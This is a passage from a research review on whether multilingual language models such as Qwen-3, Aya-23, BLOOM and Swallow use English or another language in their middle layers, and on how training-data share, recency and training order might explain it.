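- Qwen-3-8B, the original model.
- Qwen-3-Swallow-8B, which other researchers made by giving Qwen-3-8B further pretraining on Japanese.
- CAT-Thinking, which Jinnai made from the Swallow model by training it to write its reasoning in Japanese.

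All three models write out their reasoning before they answer. Jinnai applied the logit lens at the first token of that reasoning, using science questions in English and Japanese, competition mathematics, and coding problems. On the English science questions, Qwen-3 shifted to English tokens in earlier layers than the two models with extra Japanese training.

Before that shift, many of the tokens decoded from Qwen-3's layers looked Chinese. Jinnai noticed this by inspecting the tokens by eye and gives one example, a science question in English. Neither the question nor the reasoning that followed was in Chinese, so the pattern could come from a Chinese anchor, but it could also come from a model that uses both languages internally.

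The observation is too limited to decide between these explanations. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so Jinnai reports measurements only for English against non-English tokens. He warns that these can't show which of the two Asian languages a model is using. The picture covers only one question. The first token of the reasoning is often a stock opening such as "Okay", which has little meaning to represent in any language. The logit lens is least reliable in the early layers, where some of the Chinese tokens may be noise.

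Qwen-3 strongly tended to write its reasoning in English. Jinnai tried to train it directly to reason in Japanese, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for doing so. After 15,000 steps, only 6 of 192 reasoning samples contained any Japanese, and those were for tasks that explicitly asked for Japanese output. The Swallow model, by contrast, reasoned entirely in Japanese within a few hundred steps. But the language a model writes its reasoning in depends on its later training as well as its pretraining corpus, so this is weak evidence about Qwen-3's middle layers.

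### Reasoning models built on Qwen

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied written reasoning in a wider range of models, including Qwen3 and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The reasoning mostly stayed in the language of the question when that was English or Chinese, but often switched to English, Chinese or both when the question was in Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models use English, and to a lesser extent Chinese, as an internal pivot language.

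Some of this Chinese probably comes from later training rather than pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, mixed Chinese into its reasoning on Arabic questions. DeepSeek made it by training Llama 3.3, a model from the American company Meta, on the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. This process, called distillation, raised the model's language-mixing score on Arabic logic puzzles from 0.08 to 0.51, where 0 means that all the text is in one language. DeepSeek has not published the mix of languages in the distillation data.

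Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens to compare the written reasoning with the hidden states. The two contained similar proportions of each script, with a consistent bias towards Latin letters. This is evidence against Chinese as the main internal language of these models, but it doesn't show that the main language is English, since French and Spanish also use Latin letters.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, argue more directly for an internal path centred on English. They tested three Qwen2.5 models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They gave the models the same mathematics problems in 11 languages and made them reason in the language of the question.

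First, they used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer across layers. The curves were very similar in all 11 languages, so the models seem to reach the answer in much the same way in each. But every answer was a number, written identically in each language, so the ranks don't show whether the internal process is closer to English or to Chinese.

The argument for English is based on a second measurement. Liu and colleagues cut the reasoning short at various points, took the hidden state of the last token, and calculated its cosine similarity to the state for the same problem in English. The states for German, French, Chinese and other languages with plenty of training text were consistently closer to the English states than those for Swahili and Telugu were.

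They did not use Chinese as a reference in the same way. They also compared each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to all the other languages. Chinese was one of the nine languages in that average, which could hide a high similarity to Chinese. Suppose the model's states for German text have a similarity of 0.80 to English, 0.85 to Chinese and 0.60 to each of the other eight languages (invented numbers). The average for the nine is then 0.63, so English appears to be by far the closest language, although Chinese is closer.

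Chinese would have been a reasonable reference, because these models work about as well in Chinese as in English. Liu and colleagues cut each model's reasoning short at different points and averaged how often it gave the right answer. The 7B model scored 0.53 in Chinese and 0.52 in English, the 14B model 0.62 and 0.59, and the 32B model 0.70 and 0.75. The similarity results show that well-resourced languages share much of their representation in these models, but not that English is at the centre of it.

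Even if English is the closest, pretraining might not be the reason. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to English-centred training after pretraining. They compared the distilled 32B model with two others built on the same Qwen2.5 base, but they compared only the models' answers, not their hidden states.

### Testing a documented Chinese majority

Other probes have not yet filled the gap. None of the 12 models that Bayazit and colleagues compared comes from a Chinese developer. Their Gaussian probe might not have helped with Qwen3 anyway, since Holmström and colleagues found that the probe discards nearly all the information about language in Qwen3-8B.

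CT-LLM would allow a much cleaner test, because its developers have released the model and its Chinese training corpus. Researchers could give it ordinary English text and decode its middle layers into words. If Chinese words were more probable than English ones there, neither the prompt nor the answer could explain it, since both would be in English. That would be good evidence that the majority language in training anchors the model's internal space. If English words were more probable, that would count against the simple version of this view, because CT-LLM saw 2.7 times as much Chinese as English.

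The result would be harder to interpret if neither language clearly led in the middle layers. Llama 2's corpus had several hundred times as much English as any other identified language, so Chinese's lead of 2.7 to 1 may be too small to produce an anchor. Researchers could check this by training a second model with the same design and tokenizer but with the amounts of Chinese and English swapped. If corpus share is what matters, the balance between the two languages in the middle layers should shift towards English, even if neither model has a clear anchor.

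## Models trained on balanced or many-language corpora

If a language's share of the training text determines whether a model uses it internally, English should lose its lead in models whose training text has no dominant language. English does tend to be weaker in such models, but it is still prominent in the middle layers of Cohere's Aya-23 models, which researchers often use for this test. It is unclear whether this counts against the prediction, because Cohere has not published how much of Aya-23's training text was English.

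### What "balanced" means

Researchers describe very different corpora as "balanced". The term covers LLM-jp-3's nearly even split between English and Japanese and Jais's two-to-one split between English and Arabic. *Language-Specific Neurons* also applies it to BLOOM's corpus, which is about 30% English. The cloze results that Zhong and colleagues found for LLM-jp-3, Lucie and Jais don't help show whether training data decides a model's internal language, because the prompts were already in each model's specialised language.

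The only public figure for Aya-23 is the number of languages it supports, 23, and a corpus can include that many languages and still be 80% English. Trinley and colleagues call its pretraining corpus balanced but add that it isn't public. *Multilingual Arbitrage* (2024) describes the 8B version as based on Cohere's Command model and a collection of multilingual instructions, so the pretraining text and the later instructions could have had quite different language mixes. The pretraining mix probably matters more, because instruction tuning hardly changed the latent-language readings that Bayazit and colleagues took from other models. If Command learned mostly from English, even a perfectly balanced set of instructions might not stop Aya-23 from using English internally.

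### Aya-23 on translation prompts

Trinley and colleagues compared Aya-23-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained mainly on English, and Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B, a version of Llama 2 trained further on Chinese. The translation prompts each had five solved examples and came from the word lists of Dumas and colleagues, which cover 13 languages. Trinley and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and added up the probabilities of all accepted synonyms in each language, using a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches.

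The three models behaved differently when they translated from English to Chinese:

- In Aya-23, several languages were active between layers 20 and 27. They included Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target, but English was the strongest.
- In Llama 3.1, English led until Chinese took over in the final layers, and few other languages appeared.
- In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese led through most of the layers.

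Some of the English in this example may come from the prompt, since English was the source language. But the prompt can't explain all of it, because Bayazit and colleagues kept English out of their translation prompts and still found some English in Aya-23, less than in Llama 2 but more than in Apertus. The Japanese fits the view that a model uses the nearest available language, but it may also come partly from characters that Japanese shares with Chinese. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap probably remains in the word lists.

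They also compared the models over 54 translation tasks, using the area under each language's probability curve. They report that Aya-23 differed significantly from Llama 3.1 for 8 of the 13 languages, but they name only seven: German, Russian, Chinese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Italian. Because English isn't among those named, the test's evidence that English is less active in Aya-23 is weaker than its evidence that other languages are more active.

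Even the difference in the other languages may partly reflect translation ability. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Russian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean, and the area under a whole curve includes the last layers, where the answer appears. A model that translates into Korean more reliably would have a larger area for Korean even if its middle layers used Korean no more than another model's did.

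In a second experiment, Trinley and colleagues found little sign that training data determines which neurons languages share. They replaced some words in French and Chinese sentences with English, Spanish, Italian, Japanese or Korean ones, and measured how much the most active neurons overlapped between mixtures with the same base language. French-based mixtures overlapped slightly more than Chinese-based ones in all three models, even in Chinese-LLaMA-2. The average difference was only 0.004 to 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and script could easily explain it, since three of the five added languages share an alphabet with French.

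### How often words pass through English

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* looked at open-ended sentences instead of single translated words. Schut, Gal and Farquhar had four models continue prompts in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, such as a Dutch prompt that means "They grow their own". They then checked each word that a model wrote:

1. Apply the logit lens and collect the English words that it decodes.
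2. Ask GPT-4o to pick the English word closest in meaning to the word that the model wrote, and to rate the match from 1 to 5.
3. Count the word as passing through English if the rating is at least 4, which means an exact translation or a close synonym.

The researchers checked 100 of these ratings by hand. The table gives the share of words that passed through English. The averages for Gemma and Aya are rounded figures that Trinley and colleagues quote.

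| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin | Average of the four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% | about 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% | about 50% |

The Mandarin column is the most reliable because some words, such as *water*, are spelled the same in Dutch and English, so the lens output can't be assigned to one language. Tokenization doesn't explain the gap between Aya and Gemma, because their tokenizers split the Mandarin test words into almost the same number of tokens, on average 1.47 for Aya and 1.41 for Gemma.

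The models with more training languages used less English, which fits the corpus-share view if a longer list of languages means a smaller share of English. But the list doesn't explain all the differences between models. French and German are main training languages for both Mixtral and Llama, yet 63% of French words and 71% of German words passed through English in Mixtral, compared with 57% and 58% in Llama. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may depend more on English because they have less room for separate representations. Size doesn't explain Aya's result, since Aya has half as many parameters as Llama but the lowest share of words passing through English of any model.

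Dutch and Mandarin are not among Llama's eight main languages, but their rates, 51% and 55%, are slightly lower than those for French and German. If a model used English mainly to make up for a lack of text in other languages, one would expect Dutch and Mandarin to have higher rates.

The type of word also mattered. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, while prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did in Aya and Llama. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, for example, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but no English counterpart for *du* or *le*. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models handle grammatical words in the prompt's language and only meaning-bearing words near English. The concept-space reading could also explain this pattern, because the idea of a lake can match an English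 word, whereas the choice between *du* and *de la* depends on French grammar and has no English equivalent.

### Steering with English vectors

To test whether the English-like states affect the output, Schut and colleagues tried to steer the models towards a topic. They made a topic vector by subtracting the average state for one set of sentences from that for another, for instance sentences about hate from sentences about love. They added this vector at an intermediate layer, together with a second vector that pushed the model towards the desired output language:

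new state = old state + 5 × (topic vector) + 10 × (language vector)

An attempt succeeded if the model used the target word in a coherent sentence. Topic vectors from English sentences worked best overall, better than vectors from the output language, and they worked across a wider range of layers. Schut and colleagues argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from every language should have worked about equally well.

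One weakness of that inference is that English sentences may give a cleaner vector for the same concept simply because these models are generally best at English. The vectors from different languages were also similar, with a cosine of about 0.8. Comparing English with an average over several other languages would have been fairer. When Körner and colleagues made that comparison in EuroLLM, English had no advantage for Chinese or Russian output. English also had no advantage when Wu and colleagues steered Spanish text.

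Schut and colleagues found a clearer preference for English when they blended two languages. They took the hidden states for the same question about a capital city in, say, Dutch and English, and mixed them in varying proportions. Suppose that each state is the sum of a part for the answer and a part for the language. A mixture is then

α (h_Ottawa + h_Dutch) + (1 − α) (h_Ottawa + h_English) = h_Ottawa + α h_Dutch + (1 − α) h_English

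The answer stays the same for any α between 0 and 1, and only the language changes. The models did generally keep their accuracy, which supports a shared representation of the fact. All four, including Aya, were most likely to answer in English. This could reflect a bias in how the later layers choose an output language, so the fact itself need not be represented in English.

### Why the two Aya studies seem to disagree

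Trinley and colleagues conclude that Aya-23 uses several languages internally, while Schut and colleagues conclude that models make decisions close to English whatever the language of the prompt. Both can be right, because the two methods can describe the same hidden state differently. Suppose that Aya is about to write 狗, the Chinese for "dog", and that the lens gives these probabilities at one layer (invented numbers):

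| Word | Language | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| dog | English | 0.45 |
| 狗 | Chinese | 0.20 |
| 犬 | Japanese | 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.1, Trinley and colleagues would find three active languages. Schut and colleagues would count one word that passed through English. Their method could not have found the Japanese because they didn't count words from a third language.

A match at a single layer can also be enough for a word to count, even if the other layers decode to something else. The 41% rate for Mandarin therefore means that the lens found a matching English word for 41% of the Mandarin words that Aya wrote, not that Aya's middle layers are 41% English.

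The tasks differ too. A translation prompt has one correct answer and names two languages, which may make both of them more active. An open-ended sentence has many possible continuations and includes grammatical words, which lower the average rate for English. The two studies also used different sizes of Aya-23, which might contribute. Both studies found that English has a large role in Aya-23, but that other languages have a larger role than they do in models trained mainly on English.

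### BLOOM and the older dominance scores

BLOOM is a better test than Aya-23 because its mix of languages is public. An early comparison with Llama 2 appeared in *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues), which asked how well texts in other languages line up with a target language. For a text in language k and a target language c, the method moves the text's state h_k to the region of the target language:

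ĥ_k = h_k − v_k + v_c

Here v_k and v_c are the average states for the two languages. The dominance score of c is the average similarity between the moved states and the states of the same texts in c.

English scored clearly higher than every other language in Llama 2 70B, while several languages scored high in BLOOM. Tang and colleagues also found only 836 neurons specific to English in Llama 2 70B, compared with about 5,000 to 6,200 for each of six other languages. They suggest that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own, which would make sense if the shared layers already suit it.

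However, if the similarity is a cosine, a language can score high just because its average state is a long vector. Suppose two translations differ from their language averages by (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the differences have a cosine similarity of 0. After the move, the similarity of the translations is 0.71 if the target average is (1, 0) and 0.995 if it is (10, 0). The second target language would seem far more dominant even though the texts match no better.

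### Is BLOOM's missing latent language real?

Wu and colleagues found no leading language in BLOOM's middle layers, which could be due to the balanced corpus or the logit lens. There are good reasons to suspect the lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens did on the smallest version of BLOOM, which has 560 million parameters. The logit lens also often just returns the input token in BLOOM.

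That could explain why *LinguaMap* found no English bias in BLOOM 7.1B. BLOOM's layers mostly decoded to the language of the question, just as they would if the lens were repeating the input. BLOOM also answered only 16% of the multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompts were in one language, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that can't do the task may have little relevant meaning in its middle layers for the lens to detect.

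But other evidence suggests that there really is no dominant language. Tang and colleagues' dominance scores and Shani and Basirat's measurements of regions don't depend on the unembedding matrix, and neither showed a single dominant language. On factual questions, *Lost in Multilinguality* found a mixture of several languages in BLOOM even with the logit lens. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) studied BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, and found that its languages shared markedly fewer neurons than those in the paper's main comparison. If BLOOM processes its languages more separately, an anchor language would be less necessary.

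These methods have different flaws, but none of the results resembles the strong English lead in Llama 2, so BLOOM probably has no comparable anchor. A weaker bias towards English is harder to rule out, because the lens might not detect it.

Researchers might settle this with a simpler correction that keeps the tuned lens's vector b but leaves out its matrix A, so that the lens can't magnify a weak signal of the output language. They would need to train one version on English and another on, say, Chinese, in case the language of the training text biases the result. If neither version found a leading language in BLOOM, the evidence that it has none would be much stronger.

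### Does a consistent latent language improve answers?

A model without one main internal language may use different languages at different layers or for different prompts. Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, tested whether such changes make a model's answers worse. They tested LLM-jp-3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 on translation and on questions about geography and culture, with 2,000 questions per setting. To try to cause these changes, they added text about Japan or about English- or Chinese-speaking regions, followed by an instruction to act accordingly. This text filled between 20% and 100% of the maximum input length.

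They measured consistency with the logit lens, using English, Japanese and Chinese as candidates. For each language v, the score is

Score(v) = Σ KL_l × (P_l(v) + P_l+1(v)) / Σ (P_l(v) + P_l+1(v))

P_l(v) is the probability of language v at layer l, and KL_l measures how much the lens's prediction changes between that layer and the next. Both sums include only steps where the leading language at the next layer is not v. The model's score is the lowest of the three, and a low score is supposed to mean a consistent latent language.

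The results also bear on whether the anchor fades. For the questions on geography and culture, Ozaki and colleagues report the language with the lowest score in 35 combinations of question language, added text and length. Counting them gives:

| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3 | 19 | 15 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 33 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 | 24 | 0 | 11 |

Of the three models, only LLM-jp-3 often used Japanese, and neither English nor Japanese was dominant throughout. This is what the corpus-share view predicts for a model trained on a balanced corpus. Gemma 3 complicates the comparison because it sometimes switched to Chinese on Japanese questions, possibly due to the characters the two languages share.

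Ozaki and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as consistency fell, and in LLM-jp-3 it often did. On English questions with added English text, the correlation between the score and accuracy was −0.97. In Gemma 3, the same comparison gave the opposite result, +0.98. Gemma 3's accuracy dropped from 29% to 12% as the added text grew longer, while its score stayed at about 0.02. They conclude that a consistent latent language is not always necessary, because models can adapt to the target language near the final layers.

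The experiment is a weak test of that conclusion. Each correlation comes from only five lengths of added text, and a long irrelevant passage can lower accuracy without affecting the latent language. The score also depends heavily on how much the lens's whole prediction changes between layers, including changes unrelated to language. It fails even for a perfectly consistent model, because if one language leads at every layer, both sums for that language are zero.

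A model's consistency across prompts in different languages may matter more than its consistency across layers. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) proposes that large models may process each language in its own subspace, and that this limits the transfer of knowledge and leads to inconsistent answers. A model might then answer a question correctly in French but not in Korean. If so, whether a balanced model's languages share a space would be more important than which language that space resembles.

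## Models given further pretraining in a new language

Many models for languages other than English are made by further pretraining an English model, because this costs less than training from scratch. If training data decides which language a model uses internally, the middle layers of these models should shift towards the new language. Researchers have found some shift, but in most of the models they tested, the middle layers still used English more than the new language.

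### Cloze results for four pairs of models

The broadest test is the cloze experiment by Zhong and colleagues. They compared models with continued pretraining to balanced ones: Swallow to LLM-jp-3 for Japanese, ChineseLLaMA2 to Baichuan-2 for Chinese, Claire-Mistral to Lucie for French, and SambaLingo-Arabic to Jais for Arabic. They prompted each pair in its specialised language. One Japanese prompt describes an art of sound, and the answer is 音楽 ("music"). They recorded the probability of the correct answer and of its English translation at every layer.

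The three kinds of model gave different results:

- Llama 2, the English-dominant comparison, favoured English in its middle layers whatever the language of the prompt.
- The models with continued pretraining mixed the two languages. The specialised language appeared in the early layers, but most of these models relied mainly on English.
- The balanced models mainly used their specialised language from the early layers onwards, with very little English.

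Both models in a pair had the same prompts, so the language of the prompt can't explain the difference between them.

Lucie was the outlier among the balanced models because it sometimes gave the English word a higher probability than the French one. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to English answers that are also French words, since a French word could be counted as English. Lucie's training mix, which contained about as much English as French, is a less likely cause because LLM-jp-3's nearly even mix of English and Japanese did not produce the same result.

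Jais is harder to explain by corpus share. It trained on twice as much English as Arabic, yet Zhong and colleagues don't list it as an exception. Twice as much English may not be enough to outweigh the effect of an Arabic prompt. The Arabic results are also less certain, because the researchers could not fully check the word list.

The results for the models with continued pretraining are available only as curves, and the word "most" allows for exceptions. ChineseLLaMA2 may be one, because Trinley and colleagues found that Chinese had the highest probability through most layers of its 7B version when it translated from English to Chinese. Claire-Mistral seems to have changed least, since its middle layers gave French a low probability on translation prompts in every combination of languages.

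Further pretraining gave Swallow a second latent language. Zhong and colleagues' preprint also tested the models on cloze prompts in French and Chinese. Japanese was almost absent from Llama 2's middle layers on these prompts. In Swallow's middle layers it had a noticeable probability, though lower than English's. Neither the prompts nor the answers were in Japanese, so its presence in Swallow must come from the added training.

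### How much of Swallow's training was Japanese

Swallow's further pretraining was 90% Japanese, but it was short compared with what came before. The preprint gives the token counts needed to work out the shares over the model's whole training:

| Stage | All tokens | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 pretraining | 2,000 billion | 1,794 billion (89.7%) | 2 billion (0.1%) |
| Further pretraining | 100 billion | 10 billion (10%) | 90 billion (90%) |
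| Total | 2,100 billion | 1,804 billion (86%) | 92 billion (4.4%) |

The added text cut the ratio of English to Japanese from about 900 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

A shortage of Japanese text probably isn't why English stayed ahead. LLM-jp-v2.0, the balanced model in the preprint, trained on 150 billion Japanese tokens, only 1.6 times as many as Swallow. The two models differed more in English data, with Swallow training on 12 times as many tokens as LLM-jp-v2.0.

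The Japanese share of the text is probably somewhat higher than 4.4%. Swallow's developers enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 43,176, so each of its Japanese tokens may cover more text than one of Llama 2's. If each covered twice as much (a hypothetical figure), the 90 billion tokens would equal 180 billion Llama 2 tokens, and the Japanese share would be 8.3%, still far below the English share.

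### Total share, recency or starting point

Swallow's results are what we would expect if every training token counts equally, no matter when the model saw it. English would lead because it makes up 86% of the total, and Japanese would be more visible than in Llama 2 because its share is about 44 times as large.

The cloze results contradict the idea that only the last stage of training matters, though recent text might still count for more than earlier text. If only the last stage mattered, Swallow would behave like a model trained on 90% Japanese. The results for Claire-Mistral are even harder to reconcile with this idea, because that model's added text contained no English.

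A milder recency effect is still possible. Suppose that each token from the further pretraining counts as much as w earlier ones. Japanese and English would then have equal weight in Swallow when

2 + 90w = 1,794 + 10w

which gives w ≈ 22. If the language with more weight leads, Swallow's results imply only that a recent token counts for less than about 22 earlier ones. Recent text could count ten times as much and English would still lead.

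Training on English first could also matter in itself. When training on Japanese begins, the middle layers already represent meanings along directions that suit English words. Further training can improve the predictions by reusing those layers and learning to convert their output into Japanese in the final layers. If so, English could remain the main internal language even after the model had seen equal amounts of both languages. Swallow can't show whether this is true, because English was both its first language and the most common one in its training data.

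Alabi and colleagues tested an extreme case, training small added modules called adapters on the new language while the English-trained layers stayed fixed. Those layers kept decoding to English. Removing the adapters from individual layers usually had little effect, but removing those in the last two layers pushed perplexity above 100. A model can therefore learn to write a new language while keeping most of its earlier computation. Ordinary further pretraining changes all the layers, so it may not work this way.

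Knowledge seems to follow a simpler rule than latent language. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* compared models' scores on questions about Japanese culture with the computation spent on Japanese, measured as

number of parameters × number of Japanese tokens

Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of this product, whether the Japanese text came at the start or in later training. For example, a Swallow model built on Llama 3.1 scored 58.3 on one set of questions, while the model it came from scored 30.7. The original Swallow and LLM-jp-v2.0 differ in latent language more than the amount of Japanese alone would predict, which suggests that the amount of English or the order of the two languages matters too.

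### Following English and Chinese during training

In *OPENSEAL*, Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) tracked the two languages during further pretraining, whereas most studies examine a model only after that training has ended. They started from a checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B, which they describe as English-only, that had been trained on four trillion tokens. They then trained it on another 34.7 billion tokens to add ten languages used in Southeast Asia, including Chinese.

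The two versions had the same settings and the same vocabulary of 100,352 tokens. One was trained on parallel text, which pairs each sentence with its English translation, and the other on separate documents in each new language. In both, a quarter of the tokens used for further pretraining were English text from OLMo 2's earlier training, which helps a model retain what it has already learned.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied the logit lens to Chinese cloze prompts at successive checkpoints. Below layer 20 of 32, neither language had a meaningful probability. Layer 20 leaned weakly and unstably towards English. At layer 24, English dominated across the checkpoints in both versions, while the deeper layers increasingly moved towards Chinese. The versions differed mainly around layer 30:

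| | Parallel text | Separate documents |
|---|---|---|
| English in the added text | about 50% | about 25% |
| Chinese tokens added | 2.5 billion | about 2.6 billion |
| Layer 24 | English dominates | English dominates |
| Layer 30 | Chinese overtakes English late in training | Chinese overtakes earlier and more abruptly |
| Translation score, English to Chinese | 45.9 | 30.9 |
| Translation score, Chinese to English | 30.1 | 21.8 |

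The English shares are calculated from the published token counts. The parallel text contained 8.8 billion English tokens and 17.2 billion tokens in the new languages, and the repeated English text added about 8.7 billion English tokens. The Chinese figure for the second version is based on the assumption that the ten languages had equal shares. The translation scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

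Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model trained on parallel text "thinks" more in English, and suggest that this may reflect better transfer between languages. But that model's further pretraining also included about twice as much English, which might be enough to explain the difference.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a version that could separate the two explanations. It kept the English half of the parallel text but replaced the translations with unrelated text in the new languages. Its average score for translating from English was 22.0, compared with 31.1 for the model trained on real translations, so the matching sentences improved translation. They report no logit-lens results for this version. If English were as strong at layer 30 as in the model trained on real translations, the amount of English would be the better explanation.

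An earlier experiment also suggests that training on other languages strengthens a model's internal use of English when the text is paired with English translations. After Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to translate Swahili and Hindi questions into English, the English answer became more probable in the model's middle layers on prompts in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, none of which were in the translation data.

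Like Swallow, OpenSeal can't be used to tell whether a model's internal language depends on each language's total share of the training data or on the language the model was first trained on. Its 2.5 billion Chinese tokens were about 0.06% of all its training data, and Chinese would have made up less than 1% even if every added token had been Chinese. The result does show that the late layers can learn to produce Chinese answers while English still leads a few layers earlier.

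### Changes in the late layers

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found a similar concentration of changes near the output. They trained small models, with 12 layers and about 177 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. To see what changes in a model when it improves in one language, they fine-tuned it separately on Arabic, German and Chinese and compared each version with the original.

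They made the comparison with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that breaks down the computation in a model's layers into features. For an input h to one layer, the feature activations are

z = ReLU(W h + b)

where W and b are learned and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The transcoder then uses these activations to reconstruct what that layer and the later ones add to the hidden state. After fine-tuning the model, the researchers continued training the transcoder on it and measured the cosine similarity between each feature's old and new vectors. A similarity below 0.5 counted as a large change.

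For all three languages, most of the large changes were in the late layers. Features in the first layer stayed almost the same. In the last layer, the features that changed most raised the probability of tokens in the language of the fine-tuning text. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly improves the connection between the model's shared middle layers and the output language.

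The starting-point explanation predicts this pattern, but the base model already knew all three languages. Learning a new one might require larger changes in the middle layers. Some features may also have changed just because the transcoder had more training. Researchers could check this by training the transcoder on the original model for the same number of additional steps. Bayazit and colleagues also found that latent-language readings changed mostly in the late layers during pretraining.

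A different measurement suggests that a language can change internally without moving closer to English or further from it. Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, compared Qwen3 8B Base with a version given further pretraining on Japanese. For each sentence and layer, they did the following:

1. Calculate the similarity between every two tokens as 1 / (1 + d), where d is the distance between their hidden states.
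2. Connect the tokens into a tree that keeps the strongest links.
3. Count the insertions and deletions needed to turn one tree into another, and adjust for sentence length.

The further pretraining changed the trees for Japanese sentences more than those for English or Chinese ones, but the distance between the English and Japanese trees stayed about the same. Because the method compares the shapes of trees, it can't show which language's words lie closest to a state. In Jinnai's logit-lens comparison of a similar pair of models, Qwen-3 shifted to English in earlier layers than the version with more Japanese training.

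### Other differences between the models

Zhong and colleagues' pairs differ in more than the order in which the models saw each language. Any of these differences could affect how much English the lens finds:

- **Vocabulary.** LLM-jp-v2.0 has 96,867 tokens, more than twice as many as Swallow, so it can store more Japanese words as single tokens, which raises their scores. The rows for Swallow's new tokens also had only the last 100 billion tokens of training in which to develop.
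- **Base model.** Claire-Mistral came from Mistral and the other three from Llama 2, while separate teams built the balanced models with their own designs and data.
- **Token budget.** Swallow saw 2,100 billion tokens in total and LLM-jp-v2.0 saw 300 billion. Longer training might make the middle layers harder to change, whatever the language.
- **English in the added text.** Its share ranged from 25% for SambaLingo-Arabic to nothing for ChineseLLaMA2 and Claire-Mistral.

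Including English in the further training data can have a large effect on the model's parameters. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained Llama 2 7B further on Basque, once with 20% English in the mix and once with none. The two versions predicted Basque about equally well, with perplexities of 3.35 and 3.58. But after 1,000 steps, the parameters of the version without English had moved 15 times as far from their starting values. They moved further in the first ten steps than the other version's did in the whole run.

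If larger parameter changes make a model rely less on English internally, models whose further pretraining text contains no English should show the least English in their middle layers. This is untested, because Elhady and colleagues did not decode those layers. Claire-Mistral's low French probabilities don't fit the prediction, but they were measured with the flawed French word list.

The training method also affects how much a model changes. When Elhady and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and learns small corrections to them, the model changed even less than it did with English in the training data. They cite the work behind the Chinese LLaMA models as an example of this method. ChineseLLaMA2 and Swallow may therefore differ in how freely their layers could change, as well as in the language they learned.

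### A matched experiment

Researchers who study grammar have built models that separate some of these factors. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) trained 16 models on English and one of Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. English came first in half of the models, and the other language came first in the rest. Some models switched completely to the second language halfway through training, so they saw equal amounts of both. Others switched to an even mix at that point, so the first language made up 75% of their training data.

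Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, varied the step at which English was added to the training of models that had started with one of 15 other languages. The later English was added, the more the influence of the first language's grammar depended on how much that grammar differed from English. Interference from distant first languages persisted, which suggests that early training has lasting effects. But models that started English later were also trained on less of it in total, so timing and quantity changed together.

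The same approach could test latent language. Researchers could train a model on 20 billion tokens of English and then on up to 60 billion tokens of Japanese, applying the logit lens at regular checkpoints. They should train the tokenizer on equal amounts of both languages and keep it fixed. They should also hold the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, because a falling rate would give later text less effect on the model. Including small, equal amounts of French and Korean throughout would let them test prompts that contain neither English nor Japanese.

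The point at which Japanese overtakes English in the middle layers would then show which explanation fits best:

| Explanation | When Japanese should overtake English |
|---|---|
| Recent text counts for more | Well before 20 billion Japanese tokens |
| Total share decides | At about 20 billion |
| The starting point has a lasting effect | Well after 20 billion, or never |

English might also have an advantage unrelated to order or quantity, which would delay the crossover. A second model with the order reversed would reveal this. Let d be the natural logarithm of the English word's probability divided by the Japanese word's, measured in the middle layers once a model has seen 20 billion tokens of each. If a is English's general advantage and b is the net advantage of coming first, then

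d(English first) = a + b

d(Japanese first) = a − b

Suppose that d is 3 in the first model and −1 in the second (invented numbers). Then a is 1 and b is 2, so English has a general advantage of about 2.7 to 1, and the first language has one of about 7.4 to 1. A negative b would mean that recent text has the stronger effect.

The experiment would be feasible at a small scale. Nguyen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens in about 11 hours, using eight H200 processors. At that speed, the two 80-billion-token runs would take about a week in total. A model this small might share less between English and Japanese than Llama 2 does, so a clear result would need repeating with a larger model.

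## Experiments that vary the share of English directly

If each language's share of the training data determines which one a model uses internally, English should become more prominent in the middle layers each time researchers raise its share and change nothing else. Comparing released models can't test this, because the models also differ in size, tokenizer, text quality and length of training.

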